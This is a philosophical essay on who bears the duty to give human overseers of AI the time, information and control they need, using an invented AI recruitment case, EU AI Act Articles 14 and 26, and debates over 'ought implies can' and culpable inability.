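# Duties to create the capacity that human oversight of AI requires

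## What overseers are asked to do and what they need in order to do it

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, watches an AI system at work and has the power to correct, override or stop it. Lawmakers rely on oversight as a safeguard where a system's errors can hurt people, as in hiring or medical diagnosis. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires it for every system the Act classes as high-risk. The designer, which EU law calls the "provider", develops the system and decides how people can supervise it. The deployer puts the system to use and chooses its overseers.

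Overseers can be given a job without the means to do it. In an invented example, a retail chain handles job applications with an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by acting on software. The agent reads and scores each application, then emails a rejection or books an interview. The chain has told one recruitment officer to catch the agent's mistakes, especially unfair rejections. On a busy day 1,200 applications arrive, which gives her 24 seconds for each if she works eight hours without a break. Her screen shows a name, a score and one line of reasons, but not the application. Her override button changes the score in the database, but by then the rejection email has gone out and another candidate has the interview slot. Her manager judges her by how fast she fills vacancies.

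*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, lists time pressure among the things that defeat oversight. It calls controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work, "pseudo-options".

The officer has a primary oversight duty to notice and correct harmful actions by the AI system. A secondary duty is a duty to create or preserve the conditions under which someone can fulfil a primary one. Here, holding back rejection emails for a day or hiring a second officer would fulfil a secondary duty. If such duties exist, most of them fall on the designer and the deployer, though why they should requires a separate argument. The officer also has a few, such as turning up rested and telling her manager that she cannot keep up.

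### Duty and ability

Does the officer fail in her primary duty when an unfair rejection slips past her? Not if "ought implies can" is true. The principle, which philosophers usually credit to Immanuel Kant, holds that a person has a duty to do something only if that person is able to do it. In the notation of deontic logic, the logic of obligation:

O(A) → ◇A

Here O(A) means "A is obligatory" and ◇A means "A is possible". The formula's contrapositive is ¬◇A → ¬O(A), which means that if A is impossible, A is not obligatory.

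Reading 1,200 applications in a day is logically possible, so in a loose sense the officer "can" do it. The philosopher Peter Vranas, in *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (2007), defends a stricter sense. He argues that a person has an obligation at a given time only if she has at that time both the ability (the skills, physical capacities and knowledge) and the opportunity (a situation that lets her use them). His reasoning is that an obligation to do something gives a person a reason to do it, that a reason for action is always a reason for something she could potentially do, and that what she could potentially do depends, by definition, on her ability and opportunity.

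The argument depends mostly on its middle step, which Vranas grants might be more controversial than the principle itself. Opponents offer counterexamples, such as a student who went to the cinema instead of writing a paper and who, three minutes before the deadline, still seems to owe it. Vranas replies that the old duty lapses once the person becomes unable to fulfil it, and that new duties usually take its place. Whether that reply lets people off too lightly matters a great deal when they caused their own inability, but the recruitment officer did not cause hers. Other philosophers accept the principle only for the "ought" that guides a decision, and reject it for the "ought" that states an ideal. On that view, applicants still ought to get a fair hearing even when no one in the building can give them one.

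The principle excuses the officer only from what she cannot do. Suppose a careful check takes six minutes. She can then check any one of the day's 1,200 applications, but only 80 in total. She has no duty to check them all, but she still has a duty to check what she can and to choose sensibly which ones. If a manager points to one bad rejection and tells her she could have caught it, the manager is right, but it doesn't follow that she had a duty to catch every one.

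The manager may have fifteen years' experience, but that is evidence only of a general ability to recognize unfair rejections, not of the specific ability to do so in her current situation. The entry *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with two equally well-trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and ball, and nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the *specific* ability to serve. The other has no racquet and is miles from a court, so she has only the *general* ability. Vranas's "ability plus opportunity" is close to specific ability. The entry adds that some general abilities work only in a narrow range of conditions, like those of a player who can serve only when there is hardly any wind. An overseer who spots errors reliably in a quiet test session may likewise be reliable only in those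 conditions.

### Four conditions and who can supply them

Sterz and colleagues offer an account of what would give an overseer like the officer the specific ability. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask when a person can reliably do that. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it means | What goes wrong for the officer | What somebody must supply |
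|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Her override does not undo the rejection | A hold, recall or stop function that works, and time to use it |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to see the risk and to know what would avert it | She sees one line of reasons | The application itself, intelligible explanations, fewer cases to review |
| Self-control | She can decide on a course of action and follow through | She faces eight hours of near-identical screens | Rest, and work that can hold a person's attention |
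| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce risk, as her role requires | Her manager rewards speed | A role free of rival targets |

How much of each an overseer needs depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot might need a stop button, whereas someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. An overseer's epistemic access is sufficient if she knows enough to act, even if she is unsure about a lot.

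Self-control is the condition the philosophical principle is most likely to miss. Vranas counts a person as able to do something even when she cannot bring herself to do it. An officer who freezes at the thought of contradicting the system in front of her boss is therefore "able" in his sense, and the duty binds her. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, she lacks self-control and her oversight is ineffective. A deployer that did only enough to make the duty binding could therefore still have an ineffective overseer.

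Intentions pose a different problem, because well-meant management can undermine them. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the system's choices. These duties conflict when the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. The paper also suggests that accountability can backfire, because an overseer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding if she doubts that she can justify her decision well.

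People supervise reliable automation poorly because it is rational to turn to other work when a system rarely fails, and because long periods without trouble lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". An overseer may therefore be least attentive when an error does occur.

Sterz and colleagues match sixteen factors in design, personnel and workplace to the four conditions. Only training bears on all four, which may explain why it appeals to organisations that want a single remedy, but training cannot fix a control that doesn't work. They support the matching largely by argument, say that parts of it need considerable empirical research, and leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. They also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so an overseer who lacks any of them is not morally responsible for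 averting the risk, even if she is later blamed.

### Oversight and control

"Oversight" can mean stepping in before harm happens or looking into it afterwards, and the two require different tools. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) propose distinguishing *control* from *oversight*. Control acts before or during the system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them and giving people reasons to avoid more. For example, an officer exercises control if an AI agent must wait for her consent before sending a rejection, and oversight if she reads through yesterday's rejections and writes to the people the agent wronged. Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight meant to prevent harm needs some means of control.

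Manheim and Homewood criticise arrangements that look like control but are not. An organisation can put a "human in the loop" whose only role is to approve what the computer has already worked out, in a process that was not designed to use her judgement. Some machines do run safely without anyone watching each step. A fuel-injector pump, for example, works too fast for human supervision, so engineers set its limits in advance. But that depends on a formal description of every relevant situation, and Manheim and Homewood argue that designers cannot build such limits where the context shifts or nothing constrains what the system may do. An agent with an open-ended task often works under these conditions.

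The AI Act does not follow their vocabulary. Its term "human oversight" covers monitoring, reversing a decision and pressing a stop button, so it includes much of what they call control.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The Act splits the job of equipping overseers between provider and deployer. The provider's share is in Article 14. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables overseers to do five things:

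- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate". *Recital 73* of the Act's preamble, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that where appropriate the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override. Recitals explain a law but are not binding.

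Article 26(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. They can decide how to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

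The division of duties works fairly well for three of the problems in the recruitment case. The override that reverses nothing and the single line of reasons are faults in the product, and the chain is responsible for the rival target. Responsibility for the 24 seconds is harder to assign, because Article 14 allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider could write "review all rejections before sending" in the instructions and leave the chain to find the people. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, Article 14 normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. For recruitment systems, neither article sets a number of overseers or a minimum time per decision, so the officer's complaint about her workload would have to rest on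 the words "necessary support". Sterz and colleagues also find that Article 14's list covers the system's output but not its input, and that the law contains almost nothing on the overseer's intentions.

Official guidance may narrow the doubt. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, the European Commission promised further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers, while noting that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission already holds that a high-risk system stays high-risk even when a person takes part in its decisions, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The same article gives sifting CVs as an example of a high-risk purpose, so the chain cannot avoid the Act's stricter rules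 by pointing to its officer.

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both without changing their wording. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as those used in recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. For AI in regulated products, the Commission may also limit Article 14, but not Article 26, where sector rules protect people equally well.

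An exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the duties start, the duties apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, and further units of the same type and model share the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private retail chain has no such deadline. If its recruitment agent is on sale before December 2027 and the design stays the same, neither article will require anyone to give the officer more than the 24 seconds she has.

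## How one person's inability becomes another person's duty

The law may leave the recruitment officer with 24 seconds per application, but her employer and the agent's designer could still have a moral duty to give her a job she can do. The argument for such a duty has five steps:

1. Running the agent exposes applicants to a risk of unfair rejection, and somebody must guard against it.
2. The chain relies on the officer to do so, but under present conditions she cannot.
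3. Whoever must bring about a result must also see to the conditions that make it possible.
4. The chain and the designer can supply the conditions that the officer lacks, and she cannot.
5. Therefore the chain and the designer have a duty to supply them.

Philosophers have argued mostly over the move from a result to its conditions, and over whom that move binds.

### Tasks and the conditions for doing them

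The political philosopher Robert Goodin analysed responsibility for a task in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995). As Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa explain in *Designing for Responsibility* (2022), he meant an obligation to see to it that some result X comes about, rather than to perform a particular action. A person with such a responsibility must at least satisfy herself that some process will produce X, check from time to time that the process still works, and change it if it doesn't. If the officer went home at noon, she would have neglected her task even if, by luck, the agent treated everyone fairly that afternoon. Goodin adds a "negative" task responsibility to see to it that bringing about X does no harm.

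The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven built on this in a 1998 chapter about information technology in public office. A person who must bring about X, he argued, also has a *meta-task responsibility*. She must see to it that conditions make it possible to bring about X, and possible to do so without harm. He placed the same obligation on what he called "relevant others":

A must see to X → A and relevant others must see to it that A can see to X

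Sattlegger and colleagues give the example of someone who has to make the correct payments on Friday. Before then, she and the relevant others must do what they can to ensure that she will be able to pay, and must avoid doing anything that would prevent it. This duty to secure the conditions for payment applies while people can still act on it. A colleague who locks her out of the account on Thursday has already breached it, whatever anyone can or cannot do on Friday.

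Van den Hoven needed the idea because he thought some computer users cannot answer for their decisions at the moment they make them. They work in what he called an artificial epistemic niche. Rooksby's *How to be a responsible slave* (2009) summarises its conditions: nobody can follow everything the computers do, the system may contain errors, and the user must decide quickly without outside help. Van den Hoven therefore moves users' responsibility to an earlier time. They should rely on such a system only after inquiring whether it is acceptable, and the resources they put into the inquiry should be proportional to the harm they could reasonably expect if the system proved inadequate. Designers must not make it "impossible for them to live up to their obligations as users". Van den Hoven's *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* likewise assigns meta-task responsibility to both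 IT professionals and users.

Sattlegger and colleagues apply the idea to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and civil servants examined the high-scoring ones by hand. The civil servants saw the total score but not the reasons for it, and they had to pursue every case the model selected. The authority wrongly made families repay tens of thousands of euros over errors as small as a missing signature, and the government eventually resigned. Sattlegger and colleagues argue that developers and senior managers had a meta-task responsibility to enable the civil servants to use the model responsibly, and that the design undermined the conditions for doing so. It is unknown how much the score influenced the civil servants. A rigid benefits law and pressure to fund enforcement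 from repayments and fines also contributed to the harm, so better-equipped reviewers might not have prevented it.

### Why the duty cannot rest on the overseer alone

If anyone who has a task is also responsible for the conditions it requires, the officer's employer might tell her that the 24 seconds are her own problem, because she accepted the task and should have made sure that she could do it. Rooksby objects to placing the duty on the user in this way.

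Rooksby's argument starts with a man who must feed his dog and acts alone. Some of his meta-task responsibilities are *internal*, meaning they concern his own capacities and plans. For example, he must keep Saturday free and know which bus goes to the butcher. Others are *external*. If his plan depends on the butcher having chopped chicken livers, he must check whether the shop will have them and, if necessary, arrange it. She finds external responsibilities rather far-fetched even for someone acting alone, and would at least limit them to taking reasonable steps.

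These duties are much larger for an employee, who would have to make sure that her equipment works and that everyone she relies on, senior or junior, is doing their part. Rooksby argues that this demands too much of her. A system may contain bugs, a faulty model of the world or behaviour that emerges only when it is connected to other systems, and even its designers cannot guarantee that it is free of error. She could hire an expert, but she could not judge the expert's verdict either. Rooksby also sees a political problem. Information systems mix what people have typed in with what the computer has generated, and users often cannot tell which is which. A junior employee who must guarantee the accuracy of her information may therefore be responsible for uncovering falsehoods planted by her own superiors.

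Rooksby's objection applies "ought implies can" to the secondary duty itself. Just as the officer cannot read 1,200 applications in a day, she cannot rebuild the agent or double the recruitment budget, so she has no duty to do either. She keeps her internal responsibilities and can still report what she notices, which Rooksby encourages employees to do once they are away from the pressure of the moment.

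Rooksby argues that the rest of the duty falls on the group. When several people divide a large task they share, each commits herself to the whole task as well as to her own part. If one of them cannot do her part, the others must ensure that somebody does, but no particular member has this responsibility until the group decides who will take it. Matters external to each member, such as whether a colleague's equipment works, are internal to the group. The group can then appoint supervisors or commission an independent assessment, and it should distribute the work fairly and in a way that gives good results.

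Rooksby's disagreement with van den Hoven is narrower than it looks, since his "relevant others" already include people besides the user. She also acknowledges that her account is most plausible for a group of equals who decide together, and less plausible where a few members decide for everyone, as in most workplaces. A retail chain's staff, for example, never agreed among themselves how to supervise the agent. The resulting duty is better assigned to the people who made that decision than to "the group".

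The reasoning also does not obviously apply to the designer, which may be a separate company that sold the chain a product and made no commitment to fair recruitment. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, give an account that does. They distinguish *operators*, who contribute directly to what an organisation does, from *enablers*, who make it possible for others to act. Designers, manufacturers, managers and regulators can all be enablers. In their example, the safety officers and facility managers of an industrial plant fail to put crucial safety measures in place, and a mechanical failure injures a worker. The operators have an excuse because they were not responsible for implementing the measures. The enablers are to blame, though only indirectly. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks derive a second-order "duty of moral control" from such cases, and credit Goodin and van den Hoven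 with the underlying idea.

### Conflicting duties and the power to change them

Sometimes people fail because they owe several things at once. The retail chain owes applicants a prompt answer, and it also owes them a careful check before it rejects them. With one officer, who can manage 80 careful checks a day, the chain can answer all 1,200 applicants today, or it can check 80 and keep the other 1,120 waiting, but it cannot do both. TU Delft's *Dilemma of Moral Overload*, a web lecture, sets out the structure of such a dilemma in three lines. In the notation of deontic logic they are:

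O(A)

O(B)

¬◇(A ∧ B)

The agent ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both. In the lecture, "moral overload" means that scientists and engineers have more obligations than they can fulfil at the same time.

The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus drew a practical lesson from such conflicts in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). 4TU's *Engineering Ethics*, a set of lecture slides, presents it as a second-order obligation that people have when they owe both A and B. They should arrange their lives and institutions so that they can do both:

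O[(O(A) ∧ O(B)) → ◇(A ∧ B)]

Van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel applied this principle to engineering in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (2012). Engineers can often satisfy it by inventing something. For example, an electricity meter may force a choice between saving energy and protecting privacy until somebody designs one that does both. Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021), in *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, add that many dilemmas result from earlier bad decisions. A government that has cut its health budget is more likely to face tragic choices in a pandemic. Similarly, by the time the officer must choose between speed and care, the chain has already decided how many officers it employs and when the emails go out.

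Marcus's principle assumes that both duties stay in force even though nobody can fulfil them together, but not everyone accepts this. If two duties always combine into a duty to do both, then O(A) and O(B) give O(A ∧ B), and "ought implies can" gives ◇(A ∧ B), which contradicts the third line of the dilemma. A defender of Marcus has to deny that duties always combine in this way.

Marcus's principle has a more serious limit when a person has only one duty and lacks the means to fulfil it. People also call this moral overload. *What Do We Have to Lose?* gives the example of a man who believes he should attend a protest in the United States but cannot afford the flight. The matching version of the principle would be O[O(A) → ◇A]. But if "ought implies can" is true, the part in brackets is true whatever anyone does, because the duty to do A disappears as soon as A becomes impossible. Nobody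 has to do anything to satisfy this version. Marcus's principle therefore supports the chain's duty to reconcile promptness with care, but it does not explain why anyone should help an overseer who faces a single impossible task.

In *Justice and Feasibility* (2017), the philosopher Pablo Gilabert offers a way to deal with single tasks. He writes about ambitious principles of social justice, which critics often dismiss as unrealistic. He defines feasibility as a relation between an agent, an outcome and a set of circumstances. The agent has the power to bring about the outcome in those circumstances if she is able to try and the outcome would occur if she did. *Hard* constraints on that power, such as the laws of logic and physics, cancel a duty. *Soft* constraints, such as economic and cultural conditions, lower the chance of success but can change over time. When a principle conflicts with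 a soft constraint, Gilabert argues, people may have *dynamic duties* to expand their ability to fulfil it later.

Most of the constraints on the officer are soft, since no law of nature fixes the number of recruiters, what her screen shows or when the agent sends a rejection. Gilabert also warns against treating every question of feasibility as yes or no. Some obligations hold even when success is very unlikely. A father whose son will die unless he draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck should still draw a card. Similarly, an overseer who catches only one unfair rejection in ten still has a reason to look, and raising that to five in ten is worthwhile even if she cannot catch them all.

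### The means to contest a decision

A general duty to supply conditions gives a designer little guidance on what to build. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, make one part of that duty concrete. They start from *epistemic dependence*, which they define as difficulty in verifying a system's outputs independently. A dependent user may know that the system is usually right, but that does not help her recognise when it is wrong.

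Their remedy is to supply *defeaters*, pieces of information that count against the system's output. An *undercutting* defeater is information that the system is unreliable in this case. A *rebutting* defeater is independent information that the output is wrong. Suppose a recruitment system scores video interviews and gives a candidate 31 out of 100. A warning that the sound kept cutting out would undercut the score by removing the reason to trust it, although the candidate may still be weak. A work sample in which she solves problems the job involves would rebut the score, because it is evidence that she can do the job.

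Explanations of how a system works can help, but they are not enough. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine an algorithm that decides between two answers by flipping a coin. A user could understand it perfectly and still have no idea whether a given answer was right, because judging that requires information from outside the system. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had such information in 1983, when an early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and partly because he distrusted the system. A defeater, meaning evidence against what someone believes, also has to reach the person who decides, in time and in a form she will notice. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and killed 290 people.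 Their instruments showed that the plane was climbing, which an attacker would not have been doing, but this information was on screens far from the one that tracked the plane's path.

In a later paper, *Design for Operator Contestability* (2025), Veluwenkamp and Buijsman argue that designers owe operators the means to contest a system's decisions. Hiring is one setting where operators plainly need them. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* notes that human reviewers see the system's recommendation but not the reasoning behind it, and that they can object "in principle" to a system whose design favours throughput. Managers also get little feedback to learn from, since they never meet the good candidates the system wrongly rejected.

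But a designer cannot discharge the whole duty. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that recruiters who use HireVue, a product that scores recorded interviews, can in principle watch the recordings. The recordings therefore provide a rebutting defeater for many wrong scores, but recruiters work under too much time pressure to look for it. In that respect the designer has done its part, and the employer has failed to give recruiters enough time. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also advise designers to work through the ways a system might go wrong and build a defeater for each. Designers cannot anticipate every error, however, so overseers remain exposed to the errors that designers miss.

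### Whom the duty serves if the overseer has none

The argument still faces a puzzle. If the officer cannot check 1,200 applications, she has no primary duty to check them, so the secondary duty seems to have no purpose. The chain might even reduce its own obligations by making her job harder.

One solution is to start with the applicants, whose claim not to face an unreasonable risk of unfair rejection does not depend on what the officer can do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks ground their duty of moral control in this kind of risk. An agent has a "control gap" if its control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or at least imitate. They compare a drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. Both may cause terrible harm, but only the drunk driver exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk, and he does so as soon as he sets off, even if he hits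 no one. On this view, the chain wrongs applicants by running the agent without adequate control, even on a day when every rejection is fair.

This answer explains why the officer's excuse does not help the chain, but it does not establish a duty to build capacity for *oversight* in particular. If the aim is to reduce risk, anything that reduces it enough will do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept this, and say that enablers can close a control gap by increasing control or by reducing how much control the situation requires. The chain could give the officer more time, or let the agent issue only invitations and leave all rejections to people.

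Another answer gives the duty an either/or form: equip the overseer, or do not give her the task. The philosopher Christian List defends a similar condition for powerful corporations, in a passage that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks quote. He would let them operate in high-stakes settings "only if structures are in place" to make them fit to be held responsible. Applied to the officer, the condition has this form:

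O(the chain relies on her → she is able to do the task)

The duty no longer presupposes that she has a primary duty to check everything. It forbids relying on her to check while leaving her unable to do so. The chain violates the duty as soon as it does both, and making her job even harder worsens the violation.

However, the chain could also comply by dismissing her and running the agent with no overseer. Applicants would then be no better off, and might be worse off, since she does catch some errors. To rule this out, the condition has to apply to running the agent as well as to assigning the officer, and the reason must be the risk to applicants. The either/or duty therefore depends on the applicants' claim. Where the law requires human oversight, as the EU's AI Act will for newly marketed high-risk systems, the two versions have the same effect in practice, because a deployer that will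 not equip an overseer may not use the system.

The remaining answer reads "can" more broadly. The officer cannot check every application today, but with more colleagues and a better screen the checks could all be done by the spring. If "can" includes what a person can *become* able to do, she may have a duty despite her present inability. Gilabert separates the question of whether she ought to bring about an outcome if it is feasible from the question of whether she ought to do so given the constraints she faces now. The answer to the first can be yes even when the answer to the second is no, and that yes gives people a reason to work on the constraints. Vranas reads "can" more strictly and would reject a present duty to do what she can only do later. He could still accept a present duty to take the first step, since she is able to take it.

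The stretched "can" overstates the officer's ability, though. She will become able to do the job only if other people decide to help her, and an ability that depends on their decision is hardly hers. The stretched sense fits the chain much better. At six minutes each, 1,200 checks take 120 hours, or fifteen people working eight hours. A large chain can arrange that, so it cannot claim that careful checking is impossible merely because it has assigned one person. It could also slow the agent down. But the stretched sense does not cover the applicants whom the agent rejects between now and the spring. The either/or duty is the better guide for them, because it requires the chain not to rely on the capacity until it exists.

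The claim of the people at risk does most of the work in solving the puzzle, then, because it supplies the reason for the duty. The other two answers say what form the duty takes and how long its bearer has to fulfil it. This also settles a matter that the phrase "secondary duty" can obscure. A secondary duty is secondary in what it is about, namely the conditions for another duty, but it need not wait for that other duty to exist. (A case in which the overseer made herself unable to act raises different questions, because she may then be at fault for her own inability.)

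### Choosing who bears the duty

Usually several parties could improve an overseer's position, so somebody has to decide which of them must do it. Four grounds for deciding recur in the arguments above: control, knowledge, benefit and cost.

Control comes first because "ought implies can" applies to secondary duties too. If the software has no view of the full application, only the designer can add one, and only the chain can change the officer's targets or hire colleagues. Either might be able to delay the rejection emails, depending on how the product works. Control can also be indirect, as when a deployer refuses to buy a system that nobody could supervise, or when a regulator bans its use in certain settings. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks therefore spread the duty of moral control over designers, manufacturers, regulators and the public bodies that shape the conditions of use.

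Each party's share of the duty also depends on what it knows. The designer knows most about how the system fails, the deployer knows the workload, and the officer knows which cases she could not follow. An article reprinted in PDH Academy's *Engineering Ethics* (2014), a course for practising engineers, describes the limits of designers' foresight. The makers of the telephone meant it as a business tool and did not expect women at home to use it to socialise. Modern projects also split a system into such small parts that an engineer may never learn what her part will be used in. A designer may therefore have no duty to prepare for a use that it could not have predicted. It can still ask deployers what happens in practice, and once an overseer's report gives it the knowledge it lacked, ignorance is no longer an excuse.

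It seems fair that those who profit from a system should pay for its supervision. In a 2019 report, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks discuss, Karen Yeung warned that large technology companies might reap the benefits of AI-driven platforms without the burdens. The chain, which saves on recruiters, and the designer, which sells the agent, would then both owe something. But benefit alone is a poor guide to who owes what. Some applicants benefit from quick answers, and nobody thinks they should pay for the officer's colleagues. A public hospital that loses money on a diagnostic tool would still owe its patients just as much protection.

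Where more than one party has enough control and knowledge to act, cost matters in deciding who should. If a thousand employers use the same agent, the designer can add a 24-hour hold on rejections once, whereas a thousand separate workarounds would cost far more and some employers would never make one. Rooksby makes a similar point about a single organisation, saying it is unclear what employees would gain by each commissioning a check of the system when the organisation could pay for regular checks for all of them. How much cost a duty-bearer must accept is a separate question from who can act at the lowest cost.

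The grounds sometimes assign a duty to different parties. In the recruitment case, the designer may be able to improve the agent's explanations more cheaply than anyone else, while the chain gains most from the officer's work and alone decides how many people share it. It makes sense to use control and knowledge to determine who is eligible to bear a duty, and benefit and cost to choose among those eligible. The designer is then responsible for the screen and the hold function, and the chain for the staffing, the targets and the decision to switch the agent on.

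Giving a duty to "the chain" still leaves open which people must act. Sattlegger and colleagues hold that only human beings can be morally responsible, so those who run an organisation answer for it because of their office. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that organisations can be moral agents in their own right. On either view, a duty that belongs to the whole group may leave nobody obvious to answer for a disaster, as Rooksby concedes of her own view. The chain can avoid this by naming the manager who must keep the officer's workload within what the officer can check, and by giving that manager the budget and the authority to slow the agent down.

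## When the inability is self-inflicted

The recruitment officer did nothing to cause her own inability. Suppose instead that she had spent the night at a party and slept through the afternoon's rejections. She could not have caught an unfair one while asleep, but few people would excuse her. Philosophers call this *culpable inability*, meaning inability caused by a person's own earlier fault. It is awkward for "ought implies can", because the principle seems to imply that people can escape a duty by making themselves unable to fulfil it. An organisation can do this in more ways than an employee can. For example, it can dismiss the people who understood the work, scrap the procedure they used, and later report truthfully that nobody could have stepped in.

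### A promise and a trip to the cinema

In 1984 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used culpable inability to argue against the principle that "ought implies can". *Promessas impossíveis, situações de conflito moral e o princípio deve implica pode* (Ruffino, 1998) quotes his example at length. Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place, so from then on he cannot arrive in time. If the principle is true, Adams has no duty at five to meet Brown at six. But if he phones from the cinema at six, it would be natural for Brown to say "You ought to be here", even though Brown knows that he can't be.

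Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that the duty survives the inability. He thinks that "ought" merely suggests "can" in most conversations, because there is usually no point in telling people to do the impossible. (The paper *‘Ought Implies Can’* disputes this, on the ground that a speaker cannot always cancel the supposed suggestion, as speakers can with ordinary hints.)

Defenders of the principle hold that the duty lapses at five and that Adams's fault was going to the cinema. Ruffino argues that if Brown knows Adams can't come but still insists that he ought to be there, Brown is condemning him for not making sure earlier in the day that he could come.

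Vranas supports this with the case of a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at nine and boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. If he phones at 8:57 and asks what he should do, she might tell him to come back as soon as he can, but she would hardly tell him to come back by nine. If she cancels the wedding just after he boards, he is no longer to blame for missing it, but he is still to blame for boarding the plane, so the blame for boarding cannot depend on the blame for missing the wedding. Vranas traces the blame for boarding to a duty the man still had at 8:30 to avoid doing anything that would make him fail to show up.

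Vranas also argues more directly that duties can lapse before their deadline. In his example, you have promised to return a friend's rare book by nine, but you left it in a distant country. At 8:30 you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which would suit her just as well. Clearly you should buy it and give it to her. If you still had the original duty, you would owe her both copies, but you owe her only one. An opponent could reply that you owe the second copy only as a substitute for the first, which you still owe and cannot deliver. The example therefore counts against Sinnott-Armstrong's view but doesn't refute it.

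In Sinnott-Armstrong's hardest case for defenders of "ought implies can", Adams promises to meet Brown at six although he already knows that he will have no car. Adams could never have kept this promise, so the defenders cannot say that he once had a duty to keep it. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that unless Adams ought to keep the promise, there is no reason why he ought not to make it. Ruffino answers that Adams ought not to make it because he knows he will disappoint the expectations it raises in Brown. A deployer that employs no experts does the same kind of wrong when it assures a regulator that experts will review every decision.

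Adams is at fault on either view, but the views differ over when he does wrong, which matters to anyone who wants to prevent the harm. If the fault lies in going to the cinema, a friend could object at five, but if it lies only in failing to appear, nobody has grounds to object until six.

### Duties with two dates

Goldman (1976), in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, worked out how a duty can lapse without letting anyone off. She imagines promising her students a list of paper topics on Wednesday. She puts off writing it and arrives in class without one. On Wednesday she cannot hand over a list, so she has no duty then to do so. On Tuesday night she still could, and she did wrong by breaching the duty that she had then. A full statement of a duty therefore needs two dates, one for when the person has the duty and one for the act itself:

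O(t, A at t′)

This means that at time t the person ought to do A at time t′, where t′ is the same as t or later.

On Goldman's account, a person is able now to do something later if a series of steps leads to it, she can take the first step now, and each step would put her in a position to take the next. For example, someone who is typing can buy a Coke from the nearest machine five minutes from now, because she can get up, walk over and put in a coin. But if she types for another minute, someone else will buy the last can, and she will have lost the ability without noticing.

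Writing a list of paper topics has no moral value of its own. Goldman says that it has *derivative* value, because it enables her to do what she owes her students the next day. Zimmerman (1995), in *Prima Facie Obligation and Doing the Best One Can*, gives a definition from which such preparatory duties follow. Put roughly, a person ought at t to do A at t′ if and only if three conditions hold:

- some course of events still open to her at t includes her doing A at t′
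- some course still open to her does not
- for every open course in which she fails to do A, there is a better one in which she does it.

"Better" can stand for whatever a moral theory values, including keeping promises. The philosopher Fred Feldman defends a similar account in *Doing the Best We Can* (1986), in which people ought to do what they do in the best of the possible worlds still accessible to them. As time passes, some worlds become permanently inaccessible.

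Apply the definition to Adams at noon. He ought to meet Brown at six, and he can do that only if he stays away from the cinema at five. Take any open course in which he goes to the cinema. In that course he misses Brown, so there is a better one in which he meets him, and in the better one he stays away from the cinema. Every course that includes the cinema is therefore worse than some course without it, which by the definition means that he ought to stay away:

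O(noon, meet Brown at six)

Adams meets Brown only if he stays away from the cinema at five

Therefore O(noon, stay away from the cinema at five)

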